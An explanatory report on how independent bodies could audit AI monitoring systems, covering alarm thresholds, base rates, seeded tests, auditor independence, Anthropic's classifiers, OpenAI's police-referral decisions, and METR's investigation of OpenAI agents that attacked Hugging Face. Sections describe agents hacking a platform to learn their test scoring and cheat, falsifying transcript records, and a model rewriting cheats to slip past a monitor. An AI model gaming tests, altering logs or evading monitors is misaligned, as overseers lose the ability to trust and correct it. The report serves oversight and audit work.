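# Independent audit bodies for AI oversight and monitoring systems

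## What an audit of AI monitoring has to check

An independent audit body for artificial intelligence (AI) is an organisation, separate from the company that runs an AI system, that checks the company's claims and controls and reports to others, such as a regulator or the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as outside verification of leading AI companies' safety and security claims, with deep access to information the public does not have. This includes checking monitors, the software or staff that watch a system's inputs, outputs or actions and raise alarms. Many of the companies' safety promises depend on those alarms working.

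Outsiders have only begun to examine AI monitoring systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first assessment by an outsider working inside an AI company to March 2026, when one staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Inspectors already work on site in older industries such as nuclear power, banking and meat production. Here, "operator" means the organisation that runs the system under review, whether it is an AI company, a power plant or the sponsor of a drug trial.

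### From a score to an alarm

Some monitors check users' requests or the model's answers. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes classifiers, programs that sort text into allowed and forbidden, which check both in real time and block requests such as writing malware. A growing number of monitors check the actions of agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. Agents now account for a large part of the monitoring work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work inside Anthropic at any one time in August 2026.

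A typical monitor scores what it reads by how likely or how serious the harm looks. The trigger threshold is the score at which the monitor raises an alarm or a set response begins. The response varies a lot. Anthropic now has a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a testing environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Much of the monitoring of agents is slower. Software reads the transcript (the record of what the agent did) afterwards, other software filters and summarises the flagged transcripts, and a person sees some of what is left. Pistillo and colleagues report that on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50.

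An auditor of an AI monitoring system has to check four things: whether the monitor runs everywhere the operator claims, whether it catches what it should, whether its trigger threshold is sensible, and whether anyone acts on the alarms in time. Charnock and colleagues use a shorter list (coverage, accuracy, and escalation and review) that doesn't treat the threshold separately. It should be separate because, while a monitor's ability to tell harmful from harmless is a matter of engineering, someone has to choose the threshold, and that choice is partly about whose losses matter.

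### Ten million conversations a day

A hypothetical chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, which makes 100 harmful conversations a day and 9,999,900 harmless ones. The proportion of all cases that are harmful is called the base rate.

The monitor catches 90 of the 100 harmful cases, so its miss rate, the share of harmful cases that set off no alarm, is 10%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, is 0.1%, which produces about 10,000 false alarms a day. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 90 out of 10,090, or 0.9%, so a reviewer would open about 112 alarms for each real one.

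This can happen even with a good monitor. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were harmful, the same monitor would have a precision of 47% with the same two error rates. Precision is lower in the original example because harmful conversations are rarer. Their rarity also makes overall accuracy, the most natural measure of a monitor, misleading. In that example, the monitor gives the right verdict on 99.9% of conversations, but one that never flagged anything would be right on 99.999%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against overall accuracy for this reason and calculates that a false-positive rate of 1% would produce 10,000 false alarms in every million harmless actions.

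For the same reason, precision measured in a laboratory is a poor guide to precision in deployment. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity, on agents that sometimes leaked information they should have protected. The probe caught 31 of 38 leaking actions, or 82%, and flagged 5.5% of the actions in episodes where the agent had refused to leak. About 24% of its alarms were real, a manageable share for a review team, but only because leaks were fairly common in the test. At the same two rates, the chatbot example would produce 82 true alarms and about 550,000 false ones.

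Now suppose the chatbot's operator raises the monitor's trigger threshold, so that the monitor catches 70% of harmful conversations and flags only 0.01% of harmless ones.

| Per day | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 90 | 70 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| Reviewers needed, at five minutes an alarm and eight hours a day | about 105 | about 11 |

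The higher threshold avoids 9,000 false alarms but adds 20 misses, or 450 fewer false alarms per extra miss. Whether that is a good trade can't be settled by statistics, but an operator that makes it is acting as if one missed conversation matters less than 450 false alarms, and an auditor can at least ask it to defend that number. The auditor also has to insist on seeing both error rates, because an operator could truthfully announce a 90% fall in false alarms when its monitor now misses three times as many conversations. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), which tests whether monitors can detect when an agent's decision warrants disclosure, reports the catch rate and the false-positive rate side by side to prevent this confusion.

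The two kinds of error harm different people. False alarms harm users who did nothing wrong: the chatbot refuses them, a stranger reads their conversation, and they may lose their account. The operator also pays staff to handle false alarms, loses customers, and hears complaints quickly. A miss mostly harms people outside the company who may never have used the product, and the operator may never learn of it. Operators therefore have a reason to prefer high thresholds for flagging, though not an overwhelming one, since a miss that becomes public can lead to lawsuits and new laws. This incentive is also the clearest argument for letting an outsider examine the threshold.

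The audit also has to account for the size of the review team. If the operator keeps the lower threshold but employs only 11 reviewers, they get through about 1,050 alarms a day. If they review alarms in order of arrival, they find nine or ten of the 90 real ones, far fewer than the 70 they would have found with the higher threshold, even though the lower one makes the monitor more sensitive. Reading the highest scores first would fix this, but the operator would then in effect be using the higher threshold without recording it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a fixed maximum load per reviewer. When alarms exceed it, the operator would have to slow the system, pause the less important agents or add reviewers.

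### Gaps before the threshold and after it

These calculations assume that the monitor is running. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the classifiers that Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, reports that the gap covered about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

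Anthropic later ran another model over everything the contractors had typed. That search flagged 1,197 transcripts, nearly all of them from the company's own teams or from red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, so the gap probably did little harm. The logging is still a problem for auditors, because statistics drawn from the monitor's own records could have looked normal for all eleven months. An auditor can check for this by comparing a traffic count from another source, such as billing or server records, with the number the monitor recorded.

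An accurate coverage percentage can also mislead, because it doesn't show which traffic goes unmonitored. Charnock and colleagues recount that OpenAI reported less than 0.1% of its traffic fell outside its monitoring. But in July 2026, its agents broke out during cybersecurity tests and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on those tests. In the chatbot example, a 5% gap spread evenly across traffic would hide five harmful conversations a day at any threshold, while a 5% gap concentrated on the riskiest users might hide most of the harmful conversations.

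An audit also has to check how people respond to the monitor's flags. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had dismissed some flags on flawed training environments as false positives, and that the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Reviewers could easily form this habit when most flags are false. At a precision of 0.9%, a reviewer who dismisses every flag without reading it is right more than 99% of the time.

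Delay is a separate problem from misjudgement. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. Agents work fast enough to do a lot in that time. Pistillo and colleagues also point out that if a serious incident set off 5,000 flags, a team that reads 50 transcripts a week would need nearly two years to clear them, although it could presumably work faster in an emergency.

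Even when a monitor works and reviewers read its alarm promptly, what they do next can be disputed. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a person in British Columbia. Human reviewers examined it and the company banned the account. OpenAI later told a Canadian minister that it had considered telling the police but had not identified the credible and imminent planning that its rules required for a referral. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. British Columbia has since sued the company for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Nobody can know whether a call would have prevented the killings. But this case counts as a true alarm in the monitor's statistics, so an audit that checked only those statistics would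 have passed it. The province objects to a later decision, which people made by applying the company's written threshold for a referral.

Losses at each step compound. Suppose the chatbot's monitor sees 95% of the traffic and catches 90% of the harmful conversations in it, and the reviewers recognise 80% of the true alarms. Then only about 68 of every 100 harmful conversations get a response, though the operator can still advertise the monitor's 90% catch rate. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to test the whole chain at once, by planting flaws and measuring the share that get past both the monitors and the reviewers.

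### Counting what nobody saw

False alarms are easy to count because each one leaves a record that someone can review. Even before anyone reviews them, the total number of alarms limits how high the false-positive rate can be. A monitor that raises 10,090 alarms in 10 million conversations cannot have a false-positive rate much above 0.1%.

When a monitor misses a harmful conversation, it leaves no record of the miss. In the example, 10 harmful conversations are somewhere among the 9,989,910 that set off no alarm. An auditor who read a random 10,000 of these would find an average of 0.01 missed cases and would have a 99% chance of finding none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to read about 2.6 million conversations from that single day and recognise the harmful one on sight. An operator's report that it checked a random sample and found no harmful conversations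 is therefore almost no evidence that the monitor catches them all.

A better use of the same effort is to sample conversations that scored just below the alarm threshold, on the assumption that a monitor with any skill gives most harmful cases a fairly high score. Suppose the 100,000 conversations just below the threshold contain 5 of the 10 misses. A random 10,000 of them has a 41% chance of including at least one. The sample also gives the auditor an idea of how many more harmful conversations a slightly lower threshold would catch, and how many more false alarms it would raise. It cannot find harmful conversations that the monitor scored near zero, perhaps because the user wrote in code or in a language the monitor handles badly. Those may well be the cases that matter most, since someone trying to evade a monitor aims for a low score.

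The auditor needs seeded tests, which are harmful cases planted to see whether the monitor catches them. The auditor knows the right answers in advance and can plant as many cases as the budget allows, so it doesn't matter that real harmful cases are rare. Pistillo and colleagues note that American regulators already use this method in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects pictures of weapons onto airport staff's X-ray screens while they work, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator knows but they do not. Apollo Research, the organisation behind the paper by Pistillo and colleagues, has planted failures of varying severity in real agent transcripts to test monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody has published an equivalent test for the human reviewers behind those monitors.

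If a monitor catches all n planted cases and the tests are independent of one another, its true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A monitor with miss rate m has a (1 − m)ⁿ chance of catching every case, and the usual convention is to reject any value of m that makes this chance less than 5%. Setting (1 − m)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for m gives very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Thirty tests without a miss therefore show only that the monitor misses less than about 10% of cases. Three hundred lower that limit to about 1%, but a single miss among the 300 raises it to about 1.6%.

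By the same rule, finding nothing harmful in a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations puts the harmful share of unflagged traffic below 3 in 10,000. Across nearly 10 million conversations a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 daily misses.

The 3/n rule holds only if the planted cases resemble the real ones. If the auditor writes 300 crude requests for bomb recipes, the result is a tight bound on how often the monitor misses crude requests for bomb recipes. Three hundred rewordings of one request are closer to a single test than to 300. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic tested one of its training monitors on known examples of cheating by models, and the monitor reliably detected about 90% of them. Anthropic then had a model repeatedly rewrite cheats the monitor had detected, while looking at the monitor's reasoning. About 40% of the cheats in that test fell below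 the severity threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard, and it may be, but an auditor who had run only the first would not know how much worse the monitor does when a model tries to evade it.

Pistillo and colleagues concede that seeded tests plausibly overstate real detection, since human reviewers and AI models both act differently when they suspect a test. An audit body can reduce this problem by writing its own test cases, mixing them into live traffic, changing them often and telling almost nobody about them. To do this, it needs either the operator's cooperation or the power to act without it.

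### What makes a reviewer independent

Seeded tests show little if the operator writes them, sees them in advance and decides whether to share the results. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. Independence has several parts, and a reviewer can easily have some without the others.

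An operator that picks its own reviewer can shop around for a lenient one, and Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this. A reviewer who needs next year's fee from the operator also has a reason to be agreeable, even if nobody mentions the fee. They therefore ask for compulsory disclosure of financial ties and say that finding other ways to pay reviewers is urgent. Tenure covers how long the reviewer stays and who can end the appointment. A long contract gives no protection if the operator can cancel it at will.

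An auditor's access determines which of the four questions they can answer. Sampling near the threshold requires the raw scores, checking coverage requires traffic counts from outside the monitor, and testing the human reviewers requires permission to plant cases in their queue. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving auditors the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and having the operator explain any refusal. They also propose publishing detailed reports at least every quarter. The operator could redact sensitive material, but the auditor would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions.

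A reviewer without the power to compel a remedy can find that a threshold lets through 30 harmful conversations a day and publish that finding, but can't make the company change the threshold. Charnock and colleagues propose sending serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body as a last resort. Under their proposal, the reviewer could not order a change.

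A reviewer with all of these protections on paper may still become too lenient. Capture is the drift of a reviewer towards serving the interests of those it reviews, and it can happen without bribery. The reviewer may hope for more work or a job, and after months among the operator's engineers it may come to share their view of which alarms are noise. A cooling-off period, a required gap before someone may move between an auditor and the operator it audits, addresses the hope of a job, and Brundage and colleagues want one in both directions. Rotation, which replaces the auditor or the person leading the audit after a fixed time, addresses the familiarity. A newcomer has no earlier verdicts to defend, and an auditor who expects a successor to reopen the files has a reason to be careful. The objection to rotation is mostly that it loses knowledge, and auditors rely most on the operator's own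 explanations in their first year. METR found that changing one setting in Anthropic's software made agent traffic much less likely to be monitored, a flaw it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. However, the person who found it had been there for three weeks at most. Rotation also requires successors, and Charnock and colleagues count relatively few organisations that could do this work at all.

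## How AI companies set their own alarm thresholds

For now, AI companies mostly choose their own trigger thresholds and check the results themselves. Anthropic sets the thresholds on its biological and chemical weapons classifiers by running them over thousands of conversations and counting the errors. OpenAI staff read a violent user's conversations and apply a written rule to decide whether to report the user to the police.

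### Anthropic's weapons classifiers

Anthropic built these classifiers to resist jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get a model past its safety training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics, and had a model generate examples of each. They trained two classifiers on the examples. One read the user's request. The other scored the answer as the model wrote it, and cut it off once the score passed the threshold.

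To set the thresholds, the researchers tried many pairs of values and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding a cap on false alarms. For longer conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges, the cap allowed the refusal rate to rise at most 0.5 percentage points above the model's own. A computer can do this search, but someone has to choose the cap first, and the data don't determine whether it should be 0.1, 0.5 or 2.

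*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system. First, a probe that needs little computing power scores every exchange based on the model's internal activity. About 5.5% of traffic scores above the first threshold and goes to a larger classifier, which scores the request and the answer together because an answer can look harmless without the request. The system refuses if a weighted average of the two scores passes a final threshold. A false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computing time, so Anthropic can set the first threshold low.

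The table combines figures from the two papers with those in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's own summary.

| | First version (January 2025) | Two-stage version (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Success rate of prepared jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4% | One high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts by human testers |
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more, in a sample of 5,000 conversations | 0.05% of a month's traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
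| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

The two attack figures come from different kinds of test. For the older figure, Anthropic ran prepared jailbreaks about chemical weapons through the system, and language models graded the answers. For the newer figure, people spent about 1,700 hours trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of the questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

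The new system's record is one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. This suggests that the new system is harder to break, but it isn't conclusive. If both systems were equally easy to break, 198,000 independent attempts on the new one would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would find one or none about 12% of the time.

The drop in refusals is much less clear than the reduction in computation. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The 0.38% amounts to 19 conversations out of 5,000, so with sampling error the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.6%. Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the previous generation's design had a refusal rate of 0.073%. Compared with that, refusals fell by only about a third, so much of the improvement seems to have come before the two-stage design.

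In the 2025 paper, the human red-teaming result and the 0.38% figure come from different systems. Before the paper came out, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, which runs paid hunts for security flaws. They spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every forbidden question. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The 0.38% figure belongs to a later system that covered only chemical weapons and for which the paper reports only automated attacks. When Sharma and colleagues applied the later method to the prototype's longer list of weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. In a bounty programme that Anthropic mentions in its later summary, participants found one universal jailbreak in the first-generation classifiers.

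### Who could check the figures

Only Anthropic can recompute the refusal rates, because it alone holds the conversations. It tested the new system for a month in "shadow" mode, which normally means that the system scores real traffic without acting on it. The system would have refused 0.05% of all queries, including harmful ones. That figure is a rough upper limit on false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many harmful queries the system missed. It also excludes any traffic the classifiers never read, such as the contractor exchanges on which they were switched off for eleven months.

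Outsiders have had a larger role in the attack tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart CAISI and the non-profit FAR.AI all attacked versions of the system. But in the HackerOne programme on the prototype, Anthropic chose the participants, wrote the questions and graded the answers with its own models. The choice of testers matters a lot. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version of the newer design, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz infers from the company's August 2026 disclosures that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels.

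Mowshowitz also objects to the focus on universal jailbreaks. Anthropic reasons that a novice would need reliable help with many steps to build a weapon. Mowshowitz worries that someone may be stuck on only one step, so a single good answer could be enough. If he is right, a test that ignores attacks yielding five or fewer answers misses part of the danger. An audit body could ask for the number of successful attacks at every level, which Anthropic must already have to compute the published figure.

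### When the company moves the threshold

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of a much more capable model, reports that Fable 5's safeguards would trigger in under 5% of sessions. That can't be compared directly with 0.05% of queries, since a session contains many queries and the safeguards also cover other subjects, including cybersecurity. But Anthropic had clearly become much more cautious. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and passed them to a weaker model.

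Anthropic gives two reasons for releasing Fable 5 with a classifier that raises false alarms on biologists' work. The first is that the model could help someone make a biological weapon in ways that no other source could, so a missed case would do more harm than before. The second is that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This second reason is partly commercial. Biologists put up with the false alarms so that everyone else could have the model sooner. That may have been a good trade, but Anthropic made the decision and also profited from the earlier release.

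In August Anthropic rewrote the constitution with advice from inside and outside experts, retrained the classifier and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or weapons. The announcement doesn't give the share of harmful requests caught before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% drop came from fewer false alarms and how much, if any, came from missing more harmful requests.

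An average over all traffic also hides which users get the false alarms. Suppose 1% of conversations concern biology or chemistry and all the false refusals occur in them. An overall rate of 0.05% would then mean the system wrongly refuses 5% of those conversations. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false refusals on chemistry questions. An outsider can measure some of this without Anthropic's help by sending the model a few thousand harmless biology questions and counting the refusals.

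Anthropic's current model, Claude Fable 5.2, still has strong biology safeguards. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company invites biomedical research organisations to apply for Mythos, the same model with different restrictions. Anthropic has in effect set one threshold for the public and another for customers it has vetted, so an auditor would have to examine the vetting as well as the classifier.

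### OpenAI's rule for calling the police

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a user who later committed a mass shooting in British Columbia, but it did not tell the police at the time. That decision also began with software looking for misuse. CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* quotes the company's statement that "automated tools and human investigations" had identified the account. On 10 February 2026, the user, who was 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, then an educational assistant and five children at her former school, and then herself.

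The account met OpenAI's threshold for a ban but not its threshold for reporting. The exact reporting rule is hard to establish because two sources quote it differently. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by a law firm critical of the company, quotes it as requiring "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes OpenAI as looking for a "credible or imminent plan". A credible plan with no set date would qualify under the "or" wording but not under the "and" wording. "Risk" is also broader than "plan", since a person can be dangerous before making a plan. An auditor would want to see the document the reviewers were using.

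Accounts also conflict over who made the decision. Edelson, relying on Wall Street Journal reporting, writes that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity, that some wanted to contact the police, and that the company's leadership decided against it. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the province's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders overruled the safety team. That allegation rests on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal. If it is true, the decision depended on the leaders' threshold rather than the safety team's.

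The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT, as OpenAI later disclosed that she had a second account. In its court filings, OpenAI counts over 1,800 refusals of her prompts and over 500 times the chatbot advised her to seek professional help, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI cites these numbers to defend the chatbot's behaviour. They suggest that it often declined to help, but they are less reassuring about the monitoring. The filings also discuss her reaction to updates made in autumn 2025, which implies that she was still using ChatGPT months after the ban. Some of the refusals may have had nothing to do with violence, but an auditor should ask how many refusals it takes before a person reviews an account again.

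### What changed after the shooting

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026). Later that month, company representatives met Canadian ministers, who called the meeting disappointing. Two days later, OpenAI told the government that it would now refer the June 2025 account to the police, *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account* reports. The company also promised further steps to satisfy the federal government, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026).

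The same conversations led to no referral under the old rule and would lead to one under the new rule. That is weak evidence that the new rule is better, because any company would promise to catch a case it had just missed once the outcome was known. A fairer test would be to mix the file with several hundred others from the same period, remove the outcomes, and have reviewers who don't recognise the case apply the new rule to all of them. This would also show how many other people OpenAI would now report, which is the main drawback of the change.

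British Columbia sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026, seeking damages and an order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, called for strong national safeguards, as Omid (2026) reports in *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*. Victims and their families have also sued, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the total at 37 claims.

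On 7 December OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the lawsuits. It argues that it does not have the duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. If the judges agree, these cases will leave companies to set their own thresholds for calling the police. If they don't, juries may end up judging those thresholds after each disaster. Neither outcome would make anyone responsible for checking the thresholds before something goes wrong.

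### How readily a company should call the police

The first argument for a lower threshold is that the harm is large and permanent. A company also sees only what a user types, while the police may know whether the user owns a gun or whether officers have visited the house before. "Imminent" is therefore an odd requirement for a chatbot company, since a user can be days from an attack without mentioning a date. And if banned users can open new accounts, a ban without a referral to the police may do little except make the company lose track of a dangerous person.

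But many people write about violence for harmless reasons, such as writing a novel, describing abuse they have suffered, or expressing angry thoughts they will never act on. If a company banned 10,000 accounts a year over violent content, and ten of the owners would go on to attack someone, reporting them all would send the police after 999 harmless people for every dangerous one. A police visit can be frightening, and dangerous if the person is in a mental health crisis. People who expect to be reported may also stop confiding violent thoughts to a chatbot that would have urged them to get help. A global company also has to decide which countries' police it trusts with private conversations.

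The objection about numbers is strong against reporting every flagged or banned account. It is much weaker for accounts that staff have read closely and some of them want to report, because the share of truly dangerous people in that group is presumably far higher. The case for reporting these accounts seems good if there are few of them. OpenAI knows how many there are, and disclosing that number would do more to settle the argument than further debate about the word "imminent".

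The lawsuits have also changed OpenAI's incentives. An operator's usual reason to prefer high thresholds may no longer apply to police referrals, because failing to report a dangerous user can now bring dozens of lawsuits, while a mistaken report harms the user far more than the company. OpenAI may therefore start to report too many people, so a reviewer should look for both missed and mistaken reports.

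### Measured errors and human judgement

Anthropic's threshold is easier to audit, mainly because testers can tell whether an answer contains forbidden information by reading it. They can run thousands of examples, change the threshold and count again. A mistaken refusal also does little harm, since the user can rephrase the question or use another model.

Whether a referral was right depends partly on what the person would have done without it. If the police step in and no attack follows, nobody knows whether they prevented one or bothered a harmless person. A company's decision to stay silent also looks correct when nothing happens, even if the user came close to violence. OpenAI has published no error rate for these decisions, and a full one may be impossible to calculate.

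An auditor could still measure parts of the process. It could give the same files to two groups of reviewers and see how often they disagree, time the steps from flag to decision, count how often managers overrule a recommendation to refer, and ask police forces what share of the referrals they found worth pursuing. A dozen people reportedly reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account and did not all agree, which suggests that the written rule leaves a lot to reviewers' judgment.

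### What the companies disclose

Companies publish a fair amount about their monitoring, but it is mostly counts of what the monitors caught. Anthropic says on its transparency hub that it sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such cases, in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against known abuse images, which rarely goes wrong. Another 2,018 came from a classifier for new images, which is more likely to make mistakes. The count doesn't show how many of those 2,018 were correct.

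Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including attempts at biological misuse. Case studies like these show that the monitoring catches some real offenders, but not what share of them it catches.

| What a company publishes | What an outsider learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifier papers | Refusal rates and results of attack tests | Misses in real traffic |
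| Anthropic's child-safety counts | How many reports it sent, by method | How many reports were wrong |
| Anthropic's threat reports | Examples of misuse it stopped | Misuse it never noticed |
| OpenAI's statements on Tumbler Ridge | The outcome of one review | How many similar accounts it reviewed, reported or left alone |

Anthropic's risk reports go further by describing failures the company found in its own safeguards, but Anthropic still decides what to include. For the August 2026 edition, it had one of its Claude models review the draft with access to internal documents. According to The Next Web, the model objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that the model rated among the most informative. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report with the incident still redacted.

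Appeal statistics, where a company provides them, cover only the errors that users notice and contest. Users know at once when a biology question is refused, but they may never find out that a reviewer read their conversation and closed it. A person whom a company reports to the police may first hear of it from an officer. The statistics also exclude cases that the system should have flagged but didn't, because nobody appeals those.

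Individual cases are hard to examine too. Sharma said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). A federal judge has since refused to keep the conversations fully sealed, allowing only narrow redactions. The ruling came about ten months after the shooting and almost a year and a half after OpenAI's reviewers had examined the shooter's account.

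## Voluntary outside reviews of AI companies

AI companies sometimes let outsiders examine unpublished records. The company decides whether to admit the reviewers, what they may look at and, to a large extent, what they may publish. METR has done much of this work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents working inside the companies.

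### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to analyse what the agents had done, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation and its findings.

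The two sides agreed on seven questions. METR had already published a list of what such an investigation should cover, and six of the questions closely match items on it. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out three items on METR's list: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also limited the investigation to events up to 13 July, although the agents went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after that date.

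The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards from METR's review. Fortune reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. An auditor of monitoring systems would want to know why no alarm reached anyone in time, but METR had no mandate to investigate this. OpenAI wrote its own, broader report on the incident, but METR did not see it before publication or check its claims.

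OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team warned that this set might be incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board. The two sets overlapped and came to about 1,300 transcripts in all.

To check whether anything was missing, the team picked 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The comparison would reveal an accidental gap, but because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, it might not reveal material deliberately removed from both.

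METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test would score the agents, so that they could cheat on it. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained false records of commands the agents had run. All the falsifications METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Monitors and auditors both rely on these transcripts, so an auditor may need to test whether agents can alter them.

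Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. One of its analyses left out a large amount of data, and another included made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. The team noticed no lies but was not confident that it would have caught them. Using another company's model would have removed this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to agree to show its confidential transcripts to a competitor.

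The team also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly, and it could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down. The original plan was for a two-day visit. On the third visit, the team learned that a term it had taken for a phase of the agents' project was actually an agent's name. If the investigation had ended after two days, the team would have published that error and relied on the smaller set of transcripts.

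METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI limited how fast the investigators could use the models, and therefore how fast they could analyse the data. It raised that limit tenfold between the first and last visits.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and METR could tell readers whether the removals mattered. METR's private report to the company quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes. METR disclosed in a footnote that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced its judgement during drafting, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

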